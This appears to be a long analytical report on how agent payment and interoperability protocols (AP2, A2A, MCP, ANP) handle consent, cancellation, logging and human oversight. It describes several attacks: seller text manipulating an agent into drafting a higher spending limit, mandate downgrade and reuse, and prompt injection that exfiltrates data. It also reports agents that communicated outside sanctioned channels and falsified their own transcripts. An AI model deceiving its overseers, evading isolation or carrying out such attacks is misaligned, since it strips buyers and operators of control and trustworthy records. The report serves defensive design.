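Example Clauses:    19900 ≤ 20000   payment token issued
Sample Summaries:   22900 > 20000   error receipt, no token
```

The agent could try to get around the limit by writing $199 in the payment mandate for the $229 order. The token would then cover only $199, and Sample Summaries could refuse the order because it was $30 short. To buy at $229 properly, the agent has to bring the buyer back to approve that price. A merchant or credential provider can also require the buyer's approval when it cannot tell whether a purchase fits the limits.

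These checks depend on every party reading amounts in the same unit. AP2 defines the `amount_range` limit in cents, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A checker that read the buyer's limit of 20000 as dollars would allow a purchase of $20,000 instead of $200.

### What the checks catch

| What goes wrong | Do AP2's checks catch it? |
|---|---|
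| The price is above $200 | Yes, the credential provider refuses |
| The seller is not on the buyer's list | Yes, the credential provider refuses |
| The agent orders two summaries, or a different product | Yes, the merchant refuses |
| Someone attaches the payment approval to another order | Yes, the hashes differ |
| The agent uses the same open mandates at both firms | Only if a payment company looks for it |
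| The agent pays $199 when the other firm charges $120 | No |
| The buyer also wanted a refund guarantee, but the mandate omits it | No |
| The summary gets the notice period wrong | No |
| A seller's text led the agent to draft a higher limit, and the buyer approved it | No |

The limit on reuse is the weakest of the formal limits. If both firms charged $199, an agent could present the same open mandates to each and spend $398. Each purchase would be within the spending limit, and neither firm would see the other's order. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from doing this unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Enforcement therefore depends partly on the shopping agent's own software, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key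 in ordinary code that the language model cannot control. For repeat purchases, AP2 also has a budget limit that requires checkers to add up what the agent has already spent.

The limits can express only part of what a buyer wants. AP2's standard checkout limits cover the seller and the items, so a buyer cannot use them to require "best value" or "refundable". An industry group can define new kinds of limit, but a checker that does not recognise one must refuse the purchase. This is safe, but it makes a new limit of little use until many sellers support it.

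An agent may choose poorly within the limits because of the biases agents already show when choosing among sellers. AP2 can cap how much the buyer overpays as a result, but it can't improve the agent's choice. Compared with the $120 alternative, the buyer can overpay by at most $80.

### How a valid signature can cover the wrong purchase

AP2 protects a mandate after it is signed, but the agent drafts it before then, using product pages, sellers' messages and tool results. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a seller could exploit this drafting step.

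In their demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves. A separate component of the agent compares each draft mandate with the user's request, but a software update has changed its instructions so that it accepts differences that seem justified. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quoting tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies both into the draft. The screen shows the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction but presents them as a normal allowance, and the user approves. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera.

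Every signature in this purchase is valid and the price is within the signed limit, but the user paid 60 per cent more than the maximum they asked for.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and say so plainly when any seller may receive the money. It should also reject a maximum above the user's own limit, which requires the user to enter that limit where the agent cannot change it. If the only record of "$50" is a chat with the agent, the trusted surface has nothing to compare the draft with.

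### What security researchers have found

Aviv and colleagues catalogue 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rate eight of them as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built. In one attack, a seller's agent card lists an address for the AP2 extension that differs from the real one by a single character. A shopping agent that doesn't check the address carefully accepts the card and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protection against reusing mandates. Earlier researchers had found that attackers could reuse version 0.1 mandates or attach them to other purchases.

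In another attack, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent. The agent falsely reports that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the payment companies skip it. The weakness is in Google's sample code, which lets the agent write this risk report. Under AP2's definition of the report field, the trusted surface collects the data instead.

The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not that they are common, because Aviv and colleagues chose the weaknesses in their test system. The risk ratings also depend partly on judgement. One person assigned them, and eight others who scored a sample reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings.

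In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote mathematical models of four payment protocols, including AP2. They then used a program called Tamarin to search for any sequence of messages that would break a stated rule. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or deliberately planted problems and found 40 new ones. These figures cover all four protocols, not just AP2.

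One case concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests, often in cryptocurrency. A seller may deliver when a payment is in the Cardano blockchain's queue but not yet confirmed. If the payment then drops out of the queue, the seller doesn't get paid. The x402 specification recommends waiting for confirmation but doesn't require it. Making the wait compulsory removed the problem in the model.

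Jiang and colleagues let the modelled agent misbehave in any way the protocol allows, but such a proof covers only the rules somebody has written down. Aviv and colleagues point out that a model of the signed documents alone would miss the camera attack, which does its damage before there is anything to sign.

### Other commerce protocols and the card networks

AP2 covers only authorisation and payment. In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to checkout. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* lists Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target among UCP's partners. Mandates are optional in the August 2026 version of UCP, and a purchase uses them only if both the seller and the shopping platform support the mandate extension. The platform then signs a checkout that already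 includes the seller's signature, so changing the terms later would invalidate both signatures. Without the extension, the seller presumably relies on the platform to have obtained the person's approval.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol is unrelated to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has the same initials. In the commerce protocol, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, the seller keeps the official record of the order. The agent pays with a token limited to one seller, one checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time, so a misbehaving agent could not spend it elsewhere. But the token does not record what the person saw and approved, so the seller depends on the platform for that record.

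The card networks also want sellers to recognise agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests, which helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from other automated visitors. The protocol mainly identifies the agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* describes the aim of Verifiable Intent as a shared record of the actions a user has approved.

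| Scheme | Main evidence for the seller | What the seller takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, alone or within UCP | Signed approval of a purchase or its limits | That the approval matches what the person wanted |
| UCP without AP2 | An order from a shopping platform | That the platform obtained approval |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token limited to this seller and checkout | That the person approved this checkout |
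| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A recognised agent's signature | That the person approved this purchase |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A record of approved actions | That the record matches what the person wanted |

A seller may use several of these schemes together, since recognising an agent and proving consent are separate tasks. The schemes may also converge. Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop common standards from them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Although OpenAI backs a different commerce protocol, it is one of three organisations that chair the group on agent authentication, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

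None of this yet helps much with delegation chains. If the planning agent handed the purchase to a specialist buying agent, the buying agent could not use the buyer's open mandates, because they are tied to the planning agent's key. AP2's designers think shopping agents could in principle pass mandates to each other, but they left this out of version 0.2.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence for their own decisions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It does not assign losses. In a dispute, a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the buyer's complaint.

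The evidence is most useful when someone has broken a formal limit. If the buyer's card was charged $229 under a $200 mandate, the records would show that the credential provider released a payment it should have refused. If the firm charged $199 and delivered nothing, its signed checkout would show what it had promised.

The camera purchase is harder because the mandates would show that the user approved a limit of $80 and the seller stayed within it. They would not include the misleading catalogue text that led to the limit, so the user would need to have kept a separate copy. Stronger proof of consent could therefore leave a manipulated user worse off than one who can deny having agreed. The user's best protection may be seeing the exact limit displayed prominently before signing.

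Evidence can also go missing or name the wrong party. AP2 does not specify how long each party must keep its records. Aviv and colleagues add that a mandate for a purchase through an online marketplace may name only the marketplace, even if a hidden seller set the price and failed to deliver.

UCP describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. This description explains the purpose of each proof but doesn't establish who bears a loss. The Agentic Commerce Protocol runs on sellers' existing payment systems, so a disputed card payment would presumably go through the card network's usual process. Those processes developed around people buying for themselves, and card networks still have to decide how to treat a bad purchase by an authorised agent.

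### Announced partners and actual payments

AP2 launched with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Almost a year later, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, or even a prototype, to test. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, and its samples use mock payment providers. Companies may be running AP2 privately, but the partner count is not evidence that they are.

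Agents do make real payments by other means. DesignRush reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, though this doesn't establish that they used AP2. Jiang and colleagues cite the largest figure, a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions in 30 days, but software that pays for each web request can produce a large count from very small sums. Allen and colleagues find that cryptocurrency still lacks significant traction in payments generally, and they call for measured comparisons with conventional systems. An x402 payment doesn't need an AP2 mandate, so the x402 count doesn't show how often agents present proof of a person's consent.

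## What humans can see and stop

A payment mandate records what the buyer approved before the planning agent spent any money, but problems can also appear once the work has started. A lawyer may notice that the summaries skip the schedules, or the buyer may learn that the supplier sent the wrong contract. Someone then has to find out what the agents are doing and stop them. In the contract example, each firm's staff have direct control only over their own agent:

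| Staff of | Can observe | Can approve | Can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The task's state, updates and artifacts | Requests that the summarising agent sends back | The planning agent; they can ask the summarising firm to cancel |
| The summarising firm | The company's messages, their own agent's work, the state of the third firm's task | Their own agent's actions, and requests from the third firm | Their own agent; they can ask the third firm to cancel |
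| The third firm | The clauses they receive and their own agent's work | Their own agent's actions | Their own agent |

Nobody listed in the table can see or halt the whole chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

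### Watching a task from outside

Several people can watch the same task at once, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a server to open more than one stream for a task and requires it to send the same events to each. For example, a lawyer at the company could follow the summaries on a dashboard while the planning agent waits for the result.

The lawyer sees only what the summarising firm's software sends. "Working" looks the same whether the agent is on clause 3 or stuck in a loop. Zhang's draft asks for regular progress percentages, which could expose a stalled task, although the remote agent would supply the number itself. The lawyer still would not see:

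- the model's reasoning, which might show that it guessed at clause 22
- the tools it used, such as a web search that sent part of the contract to a search engine
- the third firm, or anyone the third firm uses
- whether anyone at the summarising firm reviews the output or gets an alert when the agent misbehaves

Users can miss even a plain failure. In Eon's account of its production system, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, a remote agent's error often arrived as an event with no text, which a framework could drop while preparing the calling model's prompt. The model then answered from the information it already had, so the user got a confident reply instead of an error. Eon's engineers now add text to every error event, but after their first attempt at this fix, the assistant kept citing one old error on every later turn.

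The stored history of a task is also incomplete. The remote agent decides which messages to keep, and messages sent before the task opened may be missing. The company should save its own copy of everything it sends and receives.

### The card has no emergency contact

Suppose the lawyer notices a problem and wants to call whoever is in charge of the summarising agent. The agent card's `provider` field contains only the organisation's name and a web address (see Google Cloud's reference for the format). The card has no standard field for the person or team that oversees the agent, a contact for incidents, or whether anyone monitors it. An operator could put these details on the page linked from `documentationUrl`, but A2A doesn't require this.

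A company with a written supplier agreement probably already has the supplier's phone number, but a client that found the agent through open discovery may have only the website. The company has never seen the third firm's card, so if that firm's agent leaked the clauses, the company would have to ask the summarising firm whom to call.

### When an agent asks a person

A remote agent can pause a task to ask for more information or for a person's approval, for example before a destructive action.

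The remote agent's operator decides which actions need approval. A2A does not require an agent to pause before it deletes a file or shares a document with another company. An agent that confidently misreads clause 22 would have no reason to pause. When the agent does ask for information, the planning agent's model may answer without showing the question to a person.

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) rates A2A's support for human escalation as absent. The paper defines escalation as requiring both a mechanism for sending decisions to a human and conditions for when to use it. Its assessment of A2A doesn't mention the authorisation-required state, which is such a mechanism. Under the paper's scale, "partial" would be a fairer rating, because A2A lacks only the conditions.

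### Following a cancel request down the chain

Suppose the supplier sent the wrong contract, with another customer's prices in it. The buyer finds out while the agents are working and tells the planning agent to stop everything.

1. The planning agent's software looks up the task's identifier, `task-4071`, and sends a cancel request to the summarising firm.
2. The firm's server tries to stop its agent. If the task has already finished, the server returns an error. Cancellation may also be impossible at the agent's current stage. If the attempt succeeds, the server returns the task with the state "canceled".
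3. The firm's software checks whether its agent opened any tasks elsewhere for this job. It finds `task-5120` at the third firm and sends a second cancel request.
4. The third firm's server tries to stop its own agent, and anything that agent has started.

The request can fail at any step, but step 3 is the easiest to overlook. A2A's definition of cancellation covers one task on one server and doesn't mention tasks that the agent has opened on other servers. The summarising firm's developers have to write the code that passes the cancellation on to those servers, and if they don't, the system works normally until someone cancels a task.

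The company may never learn that this happened. "Canceled" is the firm's own report, just as "completed" is. It is also a final state, so the planning agent can't use the task to ask whether the third firm has stopped. The agent would have to start a new task, or someone would have to phone. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for one service's cancel call, tells clients to expect no more updates on a task if the agent supports cancellation. But an agent that keeps working without sending updates would look the same to the client.

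Stopping many tasks is slower. *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain failures in groups of agents, lists the stop controls in common agent software and finds no "cancel all" in A2A. To stop 250 contracts in progress at the firm, the planning agent has to request at least three pages of tasks, with at most 100 per page, and then send 250 cancel requests. The specification advises operators to limit the rate of all requests and to watch for "excessive cancellations", so the firm's defences might slow or block an emergency stop.

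Cancelling a task also doesn't undo what it has already done. *Airlock* lists no rollback in A2A, whereas Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, can save and restore a process's state and lets an operator drop a message before it takes effect. Neither system can find everyone who has already used a bad output. If the planning agent has passed a wrong notice period to the calendar agent, the resulting reminder stays in the calendar after the summarising task stops. Both outside firms may also keep their copies of the clauses until someone asks for them to be deleted.

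### What a full stop would require

A2A's weak promise is partly realistic. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that no protocol can instantly roll back remote work that has already progressed. An agent can't unsend an email, for example. A2A could still require a server to pass cancellations on and report which ones failed.

The company can control access to its own systems more reliably. It can revoke the third firm's token for the document archive, and the archive will then refuse further requests whether or not the agent cooperates. If the token expires after ten minutes, access ends then even if nobody revokes it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that revocation must follow the same chain as delegation, so that agents further down lose the permissions they inherited.

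Revoking a token leaves several things running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* lists actions that a service accepted before the revocation, further permissions and automatic triggers that an agent created with the token, and work that several customers share. For example, the third firm's agent may have set up a weekly check of schedule 3 for changes. It may also be analysing a standard clause for two customers. If one customer revokes its token, the firm should finish that analysis on the other customer's authority.

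### Three logs of one mistake

Now suppose nobody cancels, and the third firm's agent reports that clause 22 changes nothing. The company gives notice too late and wants to know who made the mistake. Each firm may have kept a log:

```text
Company            14:00  sent contract 17           task-4071
Summarising firm   14:01  received contract 17       task-4071
                   14:03  asked about clause 22      task-5120
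Third firm         14:03  received question          task-5120
                   14:04  answered "no change"       task-5120
```

Together these entries explain the mistake, but only the summarising firm's log contains both task identifiers. If that firm has deleted the 14:03 entry or won't share it, the company cannot connect its own record to the third firm's.

The firm may never have had a log entry for the misread clause. The specification says operators "SHOULD" log security events such as failed logins and provide audit trails for sensitive operations. A misread clause isn't a security event, so a firm could follow this advice and still have no record of it. Google's 2025 guide goes further and recommends audit trails for task creation, important state changes and agents' actions, but this is also only advice. The specification also restricts sensitive information in logs, so even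 a careful firm's records may omit the text of clause 22.

Many organisations have trouble tracing agents' actions to a human sponsor, even within their own systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could do so across all their environments. An organisation that can't trace actions everywhere may still be able to trace them in most of its systems, so the survey doesn't support the paper's inference that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

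*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) also goes too far in calling it structurally impossible to attribute responsibility in a delegation chain without a shared protocol for such records. A court could order all three firms to produce their logs, and an expert could compare them. But that is slow and expensive, the logs may be gone by then, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary A2A records are a poor guide to which agent was responsible.

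### Shared identifiers and provenance

A shared trace identifier would make the logs easier to match. Google's guide recommends passing one along in a standard web header, which looks like this:

```text
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b2d84f36a1c09e4d72f8b653-3fa9c0d17be24586-01
```

The long number identifies the whole job and stays the same at every step. The shorter one after it identifies the current call and changes each time. If all three firms logged the long number, an investigator could match the company's entries to the third firm's without the summarising firm's log. The company would still need to know that the third firm exists, and the summarising firm could start a new trace instead of passing on the old one.

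With an optional A2A extension for traceability, described in *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), the remote agent returns a list of the tools and agents it called. If the second agent also supports the extension, its list can appear inside the first. The company could then see that the summarising agent had consulted the third firm. If the third firm's agent doesn't support the extension, the record ends there.

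Neither method stops a firm from changing its records afterwards. Kang and Diponegoro rate A2A's support for audit as absent because the traceability extension has no protection against tampering.

Provenance would connect the record to the answer itself. As Eon found with its data, an answer can pass from one agent to another without its source. For the contract, the summary of clause 14 could include a note that its notice period depends on the third firm's interpretation of clause 22, along with any doubt that firm expressed. The lawyer could then see which sentence to check before anyone relied on it.

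### Signed records

Each agent's software can sign a record of what it received, did and passed on. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who holds the later records can detect a change to an earlier one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of two organisations that disagree about whether one of them authorised a harmful action. A neutral party should be able to check who asked whom without trusting either side.

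*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tests signed records in a system where each agent does part of a task and forwards the rest. No agent sees the whole plan, and the last one sends the answer directly to the user.

A single malicious agent could make every task fail. It could also make an honest agent appear to be at fault by telling that agent to return the false answer. Other attacks aimed to waste resources while leaving the answer correct, for example by always choosing the least capable partner. These attacks raised the amount of text the agents' models processed by up to 7.7 times and running time by up to 3.2 times. A customer who checked only the answers would not notice them.

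Laws and colleagues then had every agent sign its actions. An automated auditor checked the signatures and used a language model to look for attacks that followed the rules. The auditor detected 98 per cent of the attacks and identified the agent responsible, with almost no added delay.

That result depends on conditions that a real chain may not meet. In the tests, malicious agents didn't work together, and all other agents followed the protocol. Two colluding firms could leave a subcontractor out of their records. All the firms would also have to adopt the same system and let the auditor see what their agents exchanged.

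A signature also doesn't make a record true. If the third firm's agent signs the statement that clause 22 changes nothing, the record shows who made the mistake but doesn't correct it. Knowing who made the mistake may be enough for the company's dispute with its suppliers.

### An identified operator may not be in control

The controls described so far assume that an agent does what its operator intends, or at least that the operator can stop it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is evidence that a well-known operator may not have this control. The investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that some had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The agents communicated through a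 store of software packages, so this was not a failure of A2A.

A signed card with OpenAI's name on it would have correctly identified the operator but revealed none of this. Likewise, the summarising firm's card shows whom to hold responsible, but not whether the firm would notice if a prompt injection took over its agent.

The falsified transcripts also matter for audits, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log and hold the signing key, as *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes for its signed record of every action. Such a log helps only if someone reads it or has set up alerts.

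### How much an operator should disclose

More disclosure would help the company's staff, but opacity has benefits beyond protecting trade secrets and simplifying integration. A full record of the summarising agent's work might contain other customers' documents, and attackers could study the agent's disclosed instructions for weaknesses. According to Google's guide, opacity also fits ordinary web security, in which neither side has direct access to the other's memory or tools.

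Privacy is also an argument for disclosure. Laws and colleagues note that keeping data with each agent limits who receives it, but agents can still forward sensitive information without the original requester's knowledge. Without a record of who received it, the source of a leak is hard to find. The company also can't object to a subcontractor it doesn't know about, or ask that subcontractor to delete its copy of the contract.

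Much of this conflict disappears if the firm discloses how it oversees its agent and keeps the agent's internal workings private. The model's reasoning is sensitive and hard to interpret, while an incident phone number is neither. A2A's extension mechanism already has room for such details. The summarising firm could add an entry like this to its card:

```json
{
  "uri": "https://clauses.example/extensions/oversight/v1",
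  "description": "Who oversees this agent and how to stop it.",
  "required": false,
  "params": {
    "incidentContact": "incidents@clauses.example",
    "humanReview": "5% of summaries",
    "subcontractors": ["references.example"],
    "forwardsCancellation": true,
    "logRetentionDays": 180
  }
}
```

The extension in the contract example is hypothetical. Kang and Diponegoro found in June 2026 that nobody had proposed an A2A extension for governance, although the mechanism would allow one. The entry a firm is most likely to resist is the list of subcontractors, because a customer could go to a subcontractor directly. The firm could share the list only with logged-in customers, through its extended card.

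These entries would still be the operator's own claims. The company could test the incident address by writing to it, but it would need an auditor to confirm that people review 5 per cent of the summaries. An operator that discloses a 5 per cent review rate may also look worse than a rival that discloses nothing, so customers or a regulator would probably have to require the information from every operator.

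### What official bodies asked for in 2026

Kang and Diponegoro name the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and SR 11-7 (American guidance on banks' use of models) as sources of requirements for auditability, human oversight and accountability. They infer that protocols need audit and escalation features. But the requirements apply to organisations and their systems, so a bank could meet them with its own staff and logs even though A2A has no such features. This becomes harder when another company does part of the work.

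The Australian report by Reid and colleagues, published in August, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single company has fewer controls available in each successive situation. The report identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

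In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It had already published a concept paper earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking companies and researchers how to handle several of the problems in the contract example:

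- what information an agent's identity should include, and how to issue and revoke its keys
- how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action
- how to connect an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve something
- how to make agents log their actions and intentions in a form that others can verify and nobody can alter
- how to trace an action back to the human who authorised it

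These are questions for a planned practice guide and place no obligations on anyone. The paper lists MCP and OAuth as relevant standards, but not A2A. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk by one of the paper's co-authors.

Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations, where staff have more control over the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the guide may not cover a planning agent that hires a firm it has never dealt with.

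## What MCP, ANP and other agent protocols assume

The planning agent could also reach the summarising firm without A2A. The firm might offer its summaries as a tool over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or publish its agent on an open network using the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). The company would still need to know whether the firm is honest about its agent, whether anyone has authorised this use of the contract, and whether a person can stop the work. The protocols differ most on authority, where several have stricter rules than A2A, but none of them checks whether a summary is right.

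### How an MCP tool call works

MCP connects an application to outside tools and data. The application's client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The application's model uses these descriptions to pick a tool. The client then calls the tool, and the result goes into the model's prompt.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, at first for use on a single user's computer. The project now reports almost half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though automated systems can download the same kit many times.

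The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, no longer keeps a session open between calls. Each request stands alone, so any of a company's servers can answer it. The change also moves security work from the protocol to developers, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. For example, if the summarising firm wants to remember an uploaded contract between calls, its server has to return a label that the client's model repeats in later calls. A server with a login should check every time that the caller may use that label. On a server without a login, the label works like a password, because anyone who learns it can use it.

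### Tool descriptions as hints

A server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool. MCP makes cautious assumptions about any that are missing:

| Annotation | What it claims if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
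| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | true |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A2A has no equivalent rule for agent cards. But MCP lets each client decide which servers to trust, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project found in March that most clients trust a server once it is installed. Once someone at the company has installed the summarising firm's server, the planning agent may therefore accept any tool annotations it provides.

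While the project was designing the annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. That depends on what the client uses it for, since a false display name does little harm but a false `readOnlyHint` could lead a client to skip the confirmation screen before a tool deletes files. The project advises enforcing limits with network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach), and using annotations mainly to inform people. In March, no client showed the annotations in its approval prompts.

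If a tool declares an output format, the server must follow it and the client should check that the results match. For a contract summary, the client could confirm that `notice_days` contains a number, but this check wouldn't catch a value of 30 when the correct answer is 90.

### Tokens and a person's approval in MCP

Logging in is optional in MCP, as in A2A, but MCP has more detailed rules for servers that use tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, which A2A agents can also use. A client requesting a token must name the server it wants to call, and that server must reject any token issued for a different server.

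If a token lacks a permission, an MCP server should name the missing one, such as `files:write`. An A2A agent that needs another permission explains what it needs in a message, which another agent may rewrite before anyone reads it. Ordinary code can handle a named permission more easily than a message.

However, a client's permissions can grow. Under MCP, a client that needs a new permission should request its old ones as well, so that earlier operations keep working. A planning agent that reads the archive in the morning and files a document in the afternoon could end up with a token for both. This conflicts with giving each task only the permissions it needs, although short-lived tokens limit the damage.

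The key principles of the Model Context Protocol require users to explicitly consent to all access to their data and all operations, and to understand what they are agreeing to. The application must get consent before it shows a user's data to a server. The specific rules for tools are weaker. A person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, and the client "SHOULD" display what it is about to send.

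A tool call also carries no evidence that anyone approved it. The summarising firm's server receives the same request whether the buyer read the confirmation screen or the company had turned that screen off. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes instead.

A server can ask for approval itself by answering a call with `input_required` and a question. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. Supabase still has to trust the client to show the question to a person.

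The US National Security Agency (NSA) concluded before the July release that MCP's specification lacked adequate protections in key areas of security and privacy. It wanted the gaps closed before anyone used MCP in security-critical systems. The July version addresses only part of this criticism. It tightened the OAuth rules, for example by requiring clients to verify which login service sent a response, but logins are still optional and human approval is still only recommended.

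### When the tool is another company's agent

MCP's rules fit a tool with a narrow, predictable job, such as looking up the weather. If the summarising firm puts its agent behind a tool called `summarise_contract`, the agent can decide what to do with the contract, including whom to send it to.

The annotations then describe very little. The firm could set `readOnlyHint` to true, since its agent reads the contract without changing it. The hint would be accurate even if the agent sent half the clauses to the third firm. `openWorldHint` would show that the tool deals with outsiders, but not which ones.

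The buyer's approval has the same limit. A good confirmation screen would show that contract 17 is about to go to the summarising firm, but MCP doesn't let the planning agent see what happens to it afterwards. MCP's privacy principles forbid the application to pass on a server's data without the user's consent, but they don't require a server to get consent before passing on the user's data.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must not pass on the token it receives and needs a separate one for any service it calls. The third firm therefore can't use the buyer's token to access the company's systems. But it also receives nothing that connects its work to the buyer, unless the summarising firm adds something like the token exchange described earlier.

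An outside agent also makes data theft easier. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Another company's agent supplies the last two, because its answers are untrusted text and every call to it sends data out. The planning agent already has the first through its usual access to the document archive. An instruction hidden in a summary could make the planning agent fetch another contract and include that contract in the next call. Annotations on individual tools can't reveal this danger, because it comes from the combination of all three.

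MCP is also adding features that overlap with A2A's. An official extension for tasks, contributed by Amazon Web Services, lets a client start a long job and check on it later. A firm could offer a two-day contract review this way without using A2A. The client would still depend on the firm's own report that the job was finished.

### ANP and decentralised identifiers

ANP is an open-source project for agents that meet on the open internet with no shared registry. *InterSAGE* describes its three layers: identity and encrypted communication, negotiation of a common protocol, and the application. In the middle layer, two agents can use ordinary language to agree on a data format and may generate the code to handle it.

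The identity layer uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID is a name that its holder can create without asking a central authority, and whose control the holder can prove with a private key. ANP's own type of DID is based on web addresses. The summarising firm's agent might be called:

```text
did:wba:clauses.example:agents:summary
```

To resolve this name, a client replaces the colons after the domain with slashes and adds a file name:

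```text
https://clauses.example/agents/summary/did.json
```

The file at that address, called a DID document, contains the agent's public key and a link to its description. This is a simplified version:

```json
{
  "id": "did:wba:clauses.example:agents:summary",
  "verificationMethod": [
    { "id": "did:wba:clauses.example:agents:summary#key-1",
      "publicKeyJwk": "the agent's public key" }
  ],
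  "authentication": [ "did:wba:clauses.example:agents:summary#key-1" ],
  "service": [
    { "type": "AgentDescription",
      "serviceEndpoint": "https://clauses.example/agents/summary/ad.json" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the planning agent has a DID of its own and calls the summarising agent for the first time:

1. It sends its DID, a random number, the current time and a signature that covers these and the firm's domain.
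2. The firm's server turns the DID into a web address and downloads the planning agent's DID document.
3. The server checks the signature with the public key in that document. It also checks that the time is recent and that it hasn't seen the random number before.
4. If everything matches, the server knows that the caller controls the DID.

The two companies did not have to open an account or exchange a secret, which is an advantage over an API key, especially for agents with no prior contact. The summarising firm can also recognise the same caller next month.

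ANP is less decentralised than its identifiers suggest, because a client has to trust the domain name system to lead to the right server and the web certificate to be genuine. An intruder who takes over `clauses.example` can replace the public key, and if the firm lets the domain lapse, whoever registers it next also gets the agent's name.

Controlling a DID doesn't show how the holder behaves, because the holder creates both the name and the key. A careless firm can complete all four steps as easily as a careful one. Xiong and colleagues distinguish the identity that a DID establishes from a reputation for good behaviour. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, every attacking agent had valid credentials, and many changed the outcome of a task.

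A DID doesn't show what an agent is authorized to do either. The firm's server can verify that the company's agent is calling, but not that the buyer may share the contract. Unlike A2A, ANP lets a DID document list a separate key for requests that a person has approved. The server can tell which key signed a request, but the firm has to trust the company to keep the approval key out of the agent's reach.

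Each agent's software also has to carry out the checks correctly. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) reports that a group that built a prototype with DIDs and signed credentials identified a weakness in putting a language model in sole charge of security procedures. The model could skip a step, either on its own or because of an injected instruction, so ordinary code should verify the signature.

The ANP white paper covers access control and accountability in less depth than identity and discovery, according to *InterSAGE*. The company would have to decide what a recognised agent may do and how to investigate its actions later.

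### AGNTCY's directory and badges

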